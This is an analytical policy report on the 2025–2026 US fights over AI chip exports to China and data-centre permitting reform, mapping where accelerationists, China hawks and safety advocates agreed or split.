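During 2025 and 2026, the most influential accelerationists in Washington pushed to sell China more chips, while safety advocates and China hawks pushed to sell it fewer. Self-described accelerationists who publicly backed tighter limits are very hard to find, so the agreement was mainly between safety advocates and hawks. The dispute split the Republicans, because the leading hawks were in the president's party but his AI adviser, David Sacks, wanted the sales.

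Throughout this period, the Trump administration kept its ban on selling China the most advanced American chips, Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The dispute was mostly about the chips just below that limit, first the H20 and then the much more powerful H200, and about whether Congress or the president should set the limit.

### The end of the Diffusion Rule

The first target was the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide system of chip quotas. Nvidia said the rule rested on "doomer science fiction", as quoted in Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. "Doomer" is a derogatory term for someone who thinks AI may destroy humanity.

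A week before the rule was due to take effect, the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) set out what could replace it. The rule was meant to balance control over the technology, promotion of American products and leverage over other governments, and a new administration could favour any of these. Favouring control would mean restricting even allies. The software company Oracle favoured promotion and urged Washington to "flood the zone". Favouring leverage would mean trading chips for concessions such as lower tariffs or a partner's promise to stop investing in Chinese AI.

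These goals match the later factions fairly well. Sacks and Nvidia argued for promotion, the hawks in Congress argued for control, and Donald Trump often seemed most interested in what he could get in return.

Carnegie wanted to keep the tiers but put more countries in the top one. It warned that if Washington tightened controls only where it had already found smuggling, smugglers would move, perhaps to India or Latin America, and officials would be playing "whack-a-mole".

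In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would replace it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Bureau did not formally repeal most of the old rule until 19 November 2026. For those eighteen months, exporters could not be sure which parts of it still applied.

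### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just under the 2023 thresholds. Three months later it told Nvidia that shipments could resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Transformer attributes the change to lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales to China.

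Nvidia's payment is hard to reconcile with either side's account of the H20. Paying did not reduce any help the chip gave the Chinese military, and if the chip gave none, there had been little reason to ban it.

Sacks had a better argument for selling. He held that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips mattered more than limiting how many they bought. On this view, a ban protects Huawei from American competition. A Chinese laboratory that builds its software around Nvidia's processors has less reason to buy from Huawei, which then has fewer customers and less money to improve its chips. The United States could also cut off the supply of American chips later.

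Nvidia also answered the military objection in its applications for export licences, arguing that the Chinese armed forces were unlikely to depend on American technology. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang defended this position to senators. If Nvidia and Sacks are both right, Chinese companies will accept a dependence that the Chinese army refuses. That is possible, since armies are more cautious than businesses. But Sacks's plan needed the cooperation of the Chinese government, which knew his argument. A government that wants its army off American chips may want its companies off them too, and in the summer of 2025 the Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the H20.

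### The GAIN AI Act

Congress's first response was the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican and a leading China hawk, proposed it in 2025 as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill that Congress almost always passes.

The act would have given American companies a right of first refusal rather than banning exports, as Transformer explains. A chipmaker that wanted a licence to sell to a buyer in a "country of concern" would first have had to offer the same chips to American companies. If none wanted them, the chipmaker could export them, provided it showed that it was not giving the foreign buyer a better price. Countries of concern included China, Russia and Venezuela, along with any country that hosted, or planned to host, a military or intelligence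 base for one of these adversaries. The act also set its limits partly by memory bandwidth, so it covered the H20, which the older thresholds had missed.

Whether this would have stopped many sales depended on whether American buyers were short of chips. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought they clearly were. He said that demand had far exceeded supply for every Nvidia chip TSMC had made since 2022, so any chip that went to China would have meant one fewer for a customer elsewhere. Huang had supported this argument by telling investors about a buzz that "everything is sold out". Nvidia later explained that he had meant chips for rent in the cloud, not chips for sale. The policy analyst Paul Triolo agreed with the distinction and suggested that waits of several months might be normal for such advanced hardware.

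Nvidia said that selling the H20 had no effect on its ability to supply anything else. Brian McGrail, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a safety group that lobbies Congress, found this hard to believe because the chips for China and America had the same components and came from the same factories, so Nvidia could in theory make more Blackwells in place of H20s. He seems to be right, because the H20 and Blackwell use the same TSMC process. Nvidia's claim could be true of H20s that it had already made and could not sell, but it is much less convincing for new ones.

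If Allen and McGrail were right, the act would have sped up American AI, because each chip that China did not get would have gone to an American company, quite possibly one training a larger model. Accelerationists who cared most about how fast American laboratories could build therefore had a good reason to support it, and campaigners for a pause had a reason to be uneasy. Yet Sacks worked to remove it from the defence bill, and a safety group defended it. Each side's view of China explains these positions better than its view of how fast AI should develop, and money also helps explain Nvidia's position.

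None of the major frontier companies, which stood to get the chips, published a formal statement on the act, although Anthropic's Dario Amodei openly supported export controls in general. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, thought the companies were afraid of Nvidia, their supplier: "They can move you to the back of the line." Some people suspected that Anthropic could risk annoying Nvidia because it also used chips from Amazon and Google. If so, the other companies' silence is very weak evidence of what they wanted.

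The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of its defence bill. Nvidia, backed by the White House, then lobbied to remove it, and the final law left it out. In his office's announcement of his next bill, carried by WBIW as *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Banks says that the administration nevertheless adopted the core principles of GAIN AI in its own rule on the H200.

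### The campaign against "doomers"

Nvidia stood to make as much as $50 billion in a year from selling AI chips to China, and it fought the GAIN AI Act by telling Republicans that the idea came from left-wing AI doomers linked to effective altruism. This puzzled many people in Washington, who had not followed Silicon Valley's argument between doomers and accelerationists. Banks called his proposal an "America First amendment" and promoted it on Steve Bannon's right-wing podcast.

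The label had some basis, since safety groups supported the act and some of them have money or staff from effective altruism. But their support didn't make the GAIN AI Act a safety measure. The bill contained no tests for dangerous models and no limit on what American companies could build. McGrail himself described it as "America First, for AI". Nvidia's other objection had more to do with the text. Its spokesman said the act would try to solve "a problem that does not exist" and restrict competition worldwide in any industry that used mainstream computing chips.

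The campaign also sorted allies by tying the bill to the people behind the Diffusion Rule. A Republican who disliked Biden's regulations could understand that connection even if he didn't care about memory bandwidth. MacKenzie replied that he thought Nvidia's opposition came entirely from self-interest, and advised taking its claims "with a grain of salt" because it had denied smuggling that was certainly going on.

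Nvidia lobbied alongside the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported in December 2026 that the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, had helped direct the association's campaign of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's sales to China. Many of the association's members sell chips and have no known opinion on whether AI will kill everyone.

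### H200 sales and the AI Overwatch Act

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, again for a cut of the revenue, this time 25 per cent. The Bureau put the decision into effect in January 2026 with a rule that had officials judge H200 applications case by case.

Banks's second bill, the AI Overwatch Act, was an answer to this. Its main provisions, as his office described them in July 2026, were:

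- It would write the ban on exporting the most advanced chips to countries of concern into law for 18 months.
- Less advanced AI chips would need a licence for each export, so that the Commerce Department could not give blanket approval.
- Before granting such a licence, the department would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not reduce American supply, take up factory capacity abroad, break existing rules on users and uses, or help unauthorised parties get remote access.
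- The department would also have to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for the whole government to win the AI race against China.

Only the certification on supply remained from GAIN AI. An official would certify that American buyers had enough chips, whereas the earlier act would have let the buyers themselves say whether they did.

The act would also give Congress 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), though Banks's announcement did not stress this provision. Banks presented the act as a way to "reinforce President Trump's policy". That is a fair description of the Blackwell ban, but Trump could keep the ban without a law for as long as he agreed with it. The act would matter most if he changed his mind, as he had over the H20.

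Banks defended the act on military grounds, saying that the winner of the AI race with the Chinese Communist Party would determine "the future of global military superiority" and that he wanted "continued American AI dominance". Americans for Responsible Innovation still backed the act, including its Victory Strategy. A group that wanted safeguards at home and fewer chips in China could accept that part of the bill as a concession to win Republican votes, while one that wanted to slow AI everywhere would have had to support it despite objecting to its aim.

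The House Foreign Affairs Committee, led by Florida Republican Brian Mast, approved the AI Overwatch Act in 2026 along with two other chip bills, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. In July senators prepared to add all three to their version of the NDAA. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese embassy objected, saying that disrupting global supply chains "serves no one's interest". Chow also noted the oddity of Congress tightening restrictions while the administration loosened them.

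### Tracking, toolmakers and rented chips

The other bills deal with ways around a ban on chip sales. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced AI chips. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced it with Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and it passed committee with no votes against. Of all the chip bills, it best fits the safety advocates' hope of verifying an international agreement.

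The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and would give their governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Faisal reports that negotiators softened the servicing rule. An early version banned the companies from servicing restricted tools in China, while the later one requires them to get American permission first. ASML expected China to provide about a fifth of its revenue in 2026, so it had more to lose from this bill than Nvidia did.

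A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from using Nvidia chips in rented data centres abroad. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) lists it among the measures lawmakers were urging colleagues to support that November. Safety advocates have less reason to unite behind it, since some would rather have Chinese developers rent chips under supervision than own them.

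### The Nvidia affair

In November 2026 news broke that Jensen Huang had had a romantic relationship with Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips and that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted ones. Jensen Huang confirmed the relationship and resigned in mid-November. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026).

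Trump stood by Huang. Huang told senators that the president had called twice while Huang was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about his return (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Huang gave evidence to House members behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December and to the Senate Banking Committee in public two days later. He said that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information or believed that she was a Chinese agent, and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer that it believed was diverting them to China. He said that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspections of Megaspeed's data centres gave the impression that its staff "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". He conceded more generally, "Regretfully, I do believe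 that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

This was a large change, because Huang and Nvidia had said there was no such smuggling until the Justice Department brought smuggling charges in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026). In *No Red Flags* (2026), published a day after the hearing, the chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman repeated their estimate that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China.

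Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from public customs records. Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A server that travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China therefore appears as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's records and an import from Taiwan in China's. China reported 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reported sending there. Some of these were ordinary servers, which the controls do not cover. But the average price on the Indonesian and Malaysian routes was $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost so much. They put the trade visible in these records at about $11 billion or more in 2026. They inferred the type of server from the price, but ordinary servers would have to be unusually expensive to account for these prices.

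### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The administration acted before Congress did. On 15 November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced new limits on renting chips and said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written them. This detail was pointed because the Bureau belongs to the Commerce Department, and White House officials were then discussing whether to push out the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Lawmakers blamed him for weak oversight of Nvidia.

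Under the new rule, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to roughly 750 H100s, which is small for a modern data centre. The rule counts linked sites together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading chips across them. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

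The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Carnegie had warned that stopping a problem in one country would lead to the same problem in others, including in Latin America, and by then this had happened.

Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and data-centre owners with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

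When the Bureau formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, it also removed the control on exporting the weights of advanced AI models. Safety advocates who had supported the rule because it might keep dangerous models from spreading lost that control on the same day that the hawks got tougher limits on chips. The two groups had wanted somewhat different things from the Diffusion Rule, and the administration kept the part that the hawks cared about.

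### Chip limits in the 2027 defence bill

The scandal increased support for the bills in Congress, which years of argument about AI had not done. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that a consensus was developing for limits on chip exports and that he favoured them. Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, issued a joint statement calling for the AI Overwatch Act in the NDAA. The two had also asked the Commerce Department in March to suspend or reconsider Nvidia's licences for China.

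Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. On 3 December, just before Huang's hearing, he agreed to attach them to the defence bill. Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), described this as the first time he had signalled support for them.

Scott and Warren then opened the hearing with speeches in which they agreed on chips and little else about AI. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Scott talks about a race to control machine intelligence and says that "losing this race is not an option". Warren wants to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence". She says that whatever people think about regulating AI, she has not met a single American who wants the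 Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. Her remark is probably the best short explanation of why the chip bills attracted such different people. Senators could vote for the bills without having an opinion about superintelligence, and the accusations against Huang were about spying and profit.

Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against the GAIN AI Act, and asked Huang, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang answered that he did not recall the comment. The exchange is weak evidence that Huang is an accelerationist who now supports export controls. But he did offer senators Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for locating its chips, and days earlier the company had said that it would require smaller cloud providers outside the United States to use it. That requirement is close to what the Chip Security Act would demand,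 although a former congressional aide had called Nvidia the bill's biggest opponent.

By then Nvidia also had less business in China to lose. It had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. Less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter, but that was well short of the $50 billion a year it had once hoped for.

The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, still opposed the measures, arguing that they could hurt American competitiveness and complicate export policy. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, also wrote a column for the conservative site Townhall, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), asking lawmakers to leave the chip industry out of the defence bill.

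Congress had not passed the NDAA as of 4 December 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version by mid-October. Leaders of both chambers had agreed to include the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts in the final text, which Bloomberg expected them to release within days. The Remote Access Security Act was not one of the three, though the AI Overwatch Act now included some language on remote access from Senator Dave McCormick.

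GAIN AI's failure in 2025 is a reason not to assume that the bills will become law. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Marketplace that the chance of at least a couple of them passing was as high as 65 per cent. He made that estimate before people had absorbed the news of Scott's decision, and he expected a bargain in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chips. Darrell West of Brookings thought that Trump would have to sign the defence bill with almost anything in it, because he wanted the military spending.

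### Who took which side

Politicians such as Banks and Scott, who wanted American AI to move fast and Chinese AI to move slowly, came closest to making an accelerationist case for export controls. Neither calls himself an accelerationist, and China is the main concern for both, so they fit better among the China hawks. Counting them as accelerationists would create an agreement between accelerationists and safety advocates only by relabeling them.

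The table lists the reasons people gave in public. Safety groups were trying to win over Republicans, so they had a strong reason to talk about supply and smuggling, whatever their other concerns. Nvidia had a similar reason to talk about competition.

| Actor | Camp | Position on chip sales to China | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Accelerationist ally in the White House | For sales; against GAIN AI | Chinese companies should stay hooked on American chips |
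| Nvidia and Jensen Huang | Accelerationist in Hausenloy's grouping; also the seller | For sales; softer by December 2026 | Sales to China do not reduce American supply; limits harm competition |
| Information Technology Industry Council | Trade group, neither camp | Against the 2026 bills | Limits could undermine American competitiveness |
| Jim Banks | China hawk | For limits; sponsor of GAIN AI and AI Overwatch | The AI race will decide military superiority |
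| Tim Scott | China hawk | For limits from December 2026 | National security comes before profit |
| Elizabeth Warren | Neither camp; wants AI regulation | For limits | The Chinese military should not use American AI |
| Bill Foster | Neither camp | For limits; co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act | Powerful chips could reach the wrong hands |
| Dario Amodei | Safety advocate who builds AI | For limits | China should not gain military dominance through AI |
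| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Safety advocates | Defended GAIN AI | Chips for China use the same parts and factories as chips for Americans |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Safety advocates | For limits | Nvidia denied real smuggling, and its claims serve its own interests |

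## Energy and permitting reform for data centres

An AI laboratory needs buildings and electricity to run its chips, and in the United States both require a long series of official approvals. Permitting reform means shortening or removing some of these approvals. Presidents Biden and Trump each signed an order in 2025 to speed up permits for AI data centres, and Anthropic published its own plan for doing so. Anthropic and David Sacks agreed on this, although they disagreed about chip sales to China. But Biden's order had made security and model testing a condition of federal help, and Trump's order dropped that condition.

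### How much electricity frontier AI needs

Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) forecast that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity by 2028. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Anthropic expected to use a 2-gigawatt data centre for a single training run in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt one in 2028. If a handful of American companies have similar needs, frontier training alone will take 20 to 25 gigawatts. Many forecasters expect inference (running finished models for users) to take about as much or more.

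Training and inference need different kinds of sites. Developers train the largest models mostly inside single data centres, where the chips can exchange data quickly, so all the power has to be supplied at one site. Inference works well in many smaller data centres near the users.

The round number makes the total look much more certain than it is. Anthropic lists a 2023 forecast of 14 to 19 gigawatts for AI worldwide in 2028, a 2024 forecast of 56 gigawatts in the United States alone, and a government laboratory's range of 74 to 132 gigawatts for all American data centres. Anthropic's target date also changed. In March 2025 the company had asked the White House for 50 gigawatts by 2027, according to the summary in *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*.

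### What slows construction

A large AI project consists of a data centre, the power plants that supply it and the lines between them, and each part needs its own approvals. The table gives the durations in Anthropic's report, most of which come from government laboratories and research groups.

| Step | Who controls it | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and other land-use permits | State and local governments | Often several years |
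| Federal environmental review | Federal agencies | Often several years |
| New transmission line, from start to finish | Mainly state utility commissions | More than 10 years on average since 2005 |
| Connecting a power plant to the grid | Utilities and regional grid operators | 4 to 6 years |
| Delivery of transformers and circuit breakers | American manufacturers | About 3 years |
| Building the data centre | The developer | 18 to 24 months |

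The federal review comes from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1969, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve, fund or carry it out. An agency can skip the study for a class of projects it has decided is normally harmless, called a categorical exclusion. Otherwise it writes a short assessment or a full impact statement. NEPA does not forbid damaging projects, but opponents can sue on the grounds that the agency left something out of its study, and a lawsuit can delay a project by years.

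NEPA applies only to federal decisions. A company that builds on private land with private money may avoid it, though it will still need local zoning approval and usually an air permit, which state officials issue under the Clean Air Act. For many data centres, speeding up NEPA reviews would remove only some of the delay.

A power plant also has to queue to connect to the grid while engineers study whether existing lines can carry the extra electricity and who should pay for upgrades. A developer can avoid part of the wait by putting generators on its own site, but states generally require separate approval for them. American companies built 55 miles of new high-voltage line in 2023, down from an average of 1,700 miles a year from 2010 to 2014.

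Most of these approvals must come before construction starts. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes up to two years to build, so Anthropic calculated that one due to open in 2028 would need its permits by 2026.

Anthropic's main proposal was to build data centres on land owned by the Defense and Energy Departments, where state and local zoning rules do not apply. Projects there would need a federal environmental review under NEPA, but Anthropic considered the exchange worthwhile because the federal government can speed up its own reviews and has little power to hurry a county. Agencies could study the general effects of data centres before anyone picked a site, and reuse old studies of the same land. The Energy Department could approve transmission lines in place of state regulators. As a last resort, the government could order utilities to connect projects critical to national security.

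Anthropic contrasted this with China, where construction permits typically take three to six months and companies added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as in the United States. It did not recommend copying China's methods, which include skipping environmental checks.

### Biden's order

In its last weeks, the Biden administration proposed a similar use of federal land. The White House's *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (2025) recommended faster permits for data centres "while protecting our other interests", and on 14 January 2025 Biden signed an order that specified some of those interests.

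The order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the Defense and Energy Departments to find at least three sites each, if possible, and lease them to companies for frontier AI data centres. The companies were to start building by January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027. They would pay all the costs and secure enough new clean power to match each data centre's electricity use hour by hour.

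The leases were also meant to carry conditions that safety advocates had wanted for years:

- Developers had to follow government standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including protection of model weights.
- They had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, to help it research and evaluate the models that they developed or ran on the site. The evaluations were to cover national-security risks and "other significant risks".
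- They had to report who was investing in the site and its models, and to limit the role of anyone the government distrusted.
- They had to take part in regular assessments of what their models meant for national security, and offer the government access to them.

These conditions applied only on leased federal land, so a developer that disliked them could build on private land and face the usual delays. The agreement with the AI Safety Institute provided for research and evaluation but did not require the institute's approval before a company trained or released a model. Still, the order gave developers land and quicker permits in exchange for letting the government examine what they were building.

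Biden's stated reasons for the executive order were national security, economic competition and clean energy. He wanted to stop adversaries from getting powerful future systems and to keep the United States from depending on other countries' data centres. The White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025) also included a promise that American families would bear no new costs.

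### Trump's order and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's order six months later, on 23 July 2025, and replaced it with a broader one. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power plants, lines and factories that supply them. Projects can also qualify if the sponsor commits $500 million, if they protect national security or if any of four cabinet secretaries designates them.

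The order directed agencies to create new NEPA exclusions for these projects. Federal loans and grants that covered less than half of a project's cost would normally no longer trigger a NEPA review. It also made the projects eligible for FAST-41, an existing system in which the government publishes a timetable for each permit so that anyone can see which agency is late. The Environmental Protection Agency was to rewrite air, water and waste rules that slowed construction, and the departments that own federal land were to offer sites.

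| | Biden's order, January 2025 | Trump's order, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Leased federal land | Federal and private land |
| Electricity | New clean power to match demand | No clean-power condition; lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment |
| Security of model weights | Condition of the lease | No condition |
| Model evaluations | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No condition |
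| Investors | Developers report them; government can limit them | No condition |
| Money | Developers pay all costs | Government may offer loans, grants and tax incentives |

Trump's order contains only general security terms. It requires financial support to be consistent with national security, and leases on military bases to take account of the base's safety.

On the same day, the administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which Sacks helped write. Its infrastructure chapter called for many of the same changes to environmental permits and for more use of federal land. It also proposed keeping equipment from foreign adversaries out of AI infrastructure and building high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies.

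The plan included some safety work. In its response, Anthropic praised the plan's support for research into interpretability (finding out how models work internally) and into methods of controlling AI systems. It also welcomed the continued role of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute) in testing frontier models for national-security risks. But the plan did not require developers to submit to testing to get faster permits.

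Anthropic "applaud[ed]" the commitment to faster permits. It criticised the administration for letting Nvidia sell the H20 to China, called for laws requiring developers to publish their safety tests, and opposed attempts to stop states from regulating AI. It did not mention the security and testing terms that Trump had revoked that day, though its statement was about the plan and those terms were in the order. A company that wanted permits mainly to get oversight would have had good reason to mention them.

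### The permitting law of December 2026

An order can only change how agencies apply the law, so supporters of faster permits also went to Congress. In December 2025, the House passed the SPEED Act, which would have amended NEPA, by 221 votes to 196 (Bloomberg Government, *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate*, 2025). The Senate then passed a broader bill of its own, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, by 62 to 33 on 19 November 2026. The House approved it by 249 to 176 on 1 December, and Trump signed it two days later.

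*Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) describes the main changes. The act limits how long lawsuits over permits can last, and narrows and shortens reviews under NEPA and the Clean Water Act. It gives the federal government more authority over where some interstate transmission lines go. It also makes permits harder to revoke, which Democrats and renewable-energy companies wanted because the Trump administration had been obstructing their projects. *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports deadlines of one and two years for environmental reviews. Congress had set the same deadlines in 2023, but agencies could extend them. Large computing customers will have to pay for the transmission that utilities build for them.

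None of these provisions concerns what a developer trains in a data centre or how it protects the result.

Oil and gas companies, wind and solar developers, manufacturers and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, lobbied for the act. *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026) notes that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the act's four main authors, wanted more renewable energy. The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) advertised faster permits, lower costs and American jobs. With such a wide coalition, the act might well have passed even if nobody in either AI camp had cared about it.

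Opponents of the bill were also mostly concerned with issues other than AI. House Democratic leaders, quoted in CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026), said that the bill "guts" NEPA and undermines the sovereignty of Native American tribes. Environmental groups expected it to bring more gas plants and pipelines. The closest thing to an argument about AI came from Oregon's two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden. According to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), they pushed for amendments that included a ban on data centres on public land. The ban would have blocked building there, which Biden, Trump and Anthropic all favoured. The Senate passed the bill without any amendments from ordinary members.

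### Different reasons for wanting data centres sooner

Accelerationists want more computing power as soon as possible because they expect it to produce better AI. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen hopes that energy and intelligence will drive each other upwards without limit. Guillaume Verdon has a simpler reason to support building power stations, because he thinks the purpose of civilisations is to use more energy. Trump's order refers to a "golden age" and technological dominance, which is closer to the language of the China hawks, some of whom also want quicker permits.

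Anthropic's *Build AI in America* cited national security, prosperity and innovation as its reasons, and its executive summary did not mention catastrophic risk. The part of Anthropic's case that bears on safety is the warning, in its response to the Action Plan, that American developers without enough power at home might have to move abroad, where foreign adversaries could access their technology.

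The Institute for Progress (IFP), whose estimates of chip supply David Feith used in the Senate, had argued for building at home before Anthropic did. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta set out the think tank's case in *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States* (2024). IFP went on to propose "special compute zones", where the government would help developers to build very large clusters quickly and the developers would meet high security standards in return. This is close to the bargain in Biden's order. (Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had also called for an American build-out in 2024.)

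Neither Anthropic nor IFP is evidence that safety groups without ties to a laboratory asked for faster permits. Anthropic is a laboratory that expected to train its own models in the 2-gigawatt and 5-gigawatt data centres, so it had a business reason to want them built soon. IFP has received money from Open Philanthropy, but its main aim is to promote scientific and industrial progress, not to prevent an AI catastrophe. Lobbying records and the thousands of responses to the White House's 2025 consultation on AI might include requests from independent safety groups. These two examples show only that accelerationists agreed with one safety-minded laboratory and one pro-progress think tank, which is not enough to establish agreement between the two camps.

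### Whether building at home makes AI safer

The safety argument for faster permits depends on the assumption that companies will build the data centres somewhere. If they build in the United States, the government can set security standards, inspect the sites and, if necessary, shut them down. It has much less control over a data centre in the Persian Gulf.

The weak point is the assumption that the data centres would have existed anyway. Suppose faster permits lead companies to build *H* gigawatts at home, and that they would otherwise have built a share *m* of this abroad. Then:

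*capacity moved under American control = m × H*

*capacity added to the world's total = (1 − m) × H*

If all the data centres would otherwise have been built abroad (*m* = 1), permits change only their location, and the argument works. If none would have been (*m* = 0), permits only bring AGI closer. With 20 gigawatts and *m* at one half, the government gains control over 10 gigawatts that would have been built abroad, and the other 10 gigawatts would not have been built at all without the permits.

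Nobody knows *m*, but it depends mostly on what is scarce. If chips are the limit, as Gregory Allen said they had been since 2022, companies will install every chip TSMC makes in one country or another, and *m* is close to 1. If electricity is the limit everywhere, quicker permits allow more computing in total, and *m* is low. *m* is hardest to judge in the case Anthropic described, where power is short in America but easier to find elsewhere. Some blocked projects would presumably move abroad, and others would be delayed or never built. Anthropic expected infrastructure shortages to start seriously limiting American AI around 2028. The end of the Diffusion Rule probably raised *m*, because the rule would have made American cloud companies keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

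A safety advocate who fears a Chinese lead might accept a low *m* because they think extra American capacity is worth having. An advocate who fears the race itself would not accept it, since the 10 extra gigawatts in the example would go to laboratories that are already racing one another.

Even a high *m* helps only if somebody uses the control that the government gains. Under Biden's order, a developer on federal land would have had to protect its weights and help with evaluations. After July 2025, the government could still have imposed such rules on data centres at home, but it no longer asked for them in exchange for permits. It kept the option to regulate later, which has some value because an American president could one day order American data centres to stop a dangerous training run. But a larger industry, with more workers and investors depending on it, will also be harder to stop.

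The argument for building compute domestically therefore still supports a bargain in which developers accept oversight in return for speed. It gives much less support to the measures in force by December 2026, which offer developers speed without requiring oversight.

### Pause campaigners and moratoriums

People who want to halt AI development are unlikely to welcome the build-out. In a 2023 *Time* article, Eliezer Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down all large computing clusters and to set a limit, lowered over time, on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Faster permits for 5-gigawatt training sites would work directly against both demands. The 2023 pause letter was milder and contained no objection to building data centres. Yet if companies kept building during a pause, they would have far more computing power when it ended, and the next models could be a bigger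 advance than the ones the pause had prevented.

A moratorium on data centres would deal with that problem, and politicians and campaigners outside the safety camp took up the idea. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium so that democracy could catch up with the technology. That month more than 200 environmental and community groups also asked Congress for one, largely because of pollution and electricity bills.

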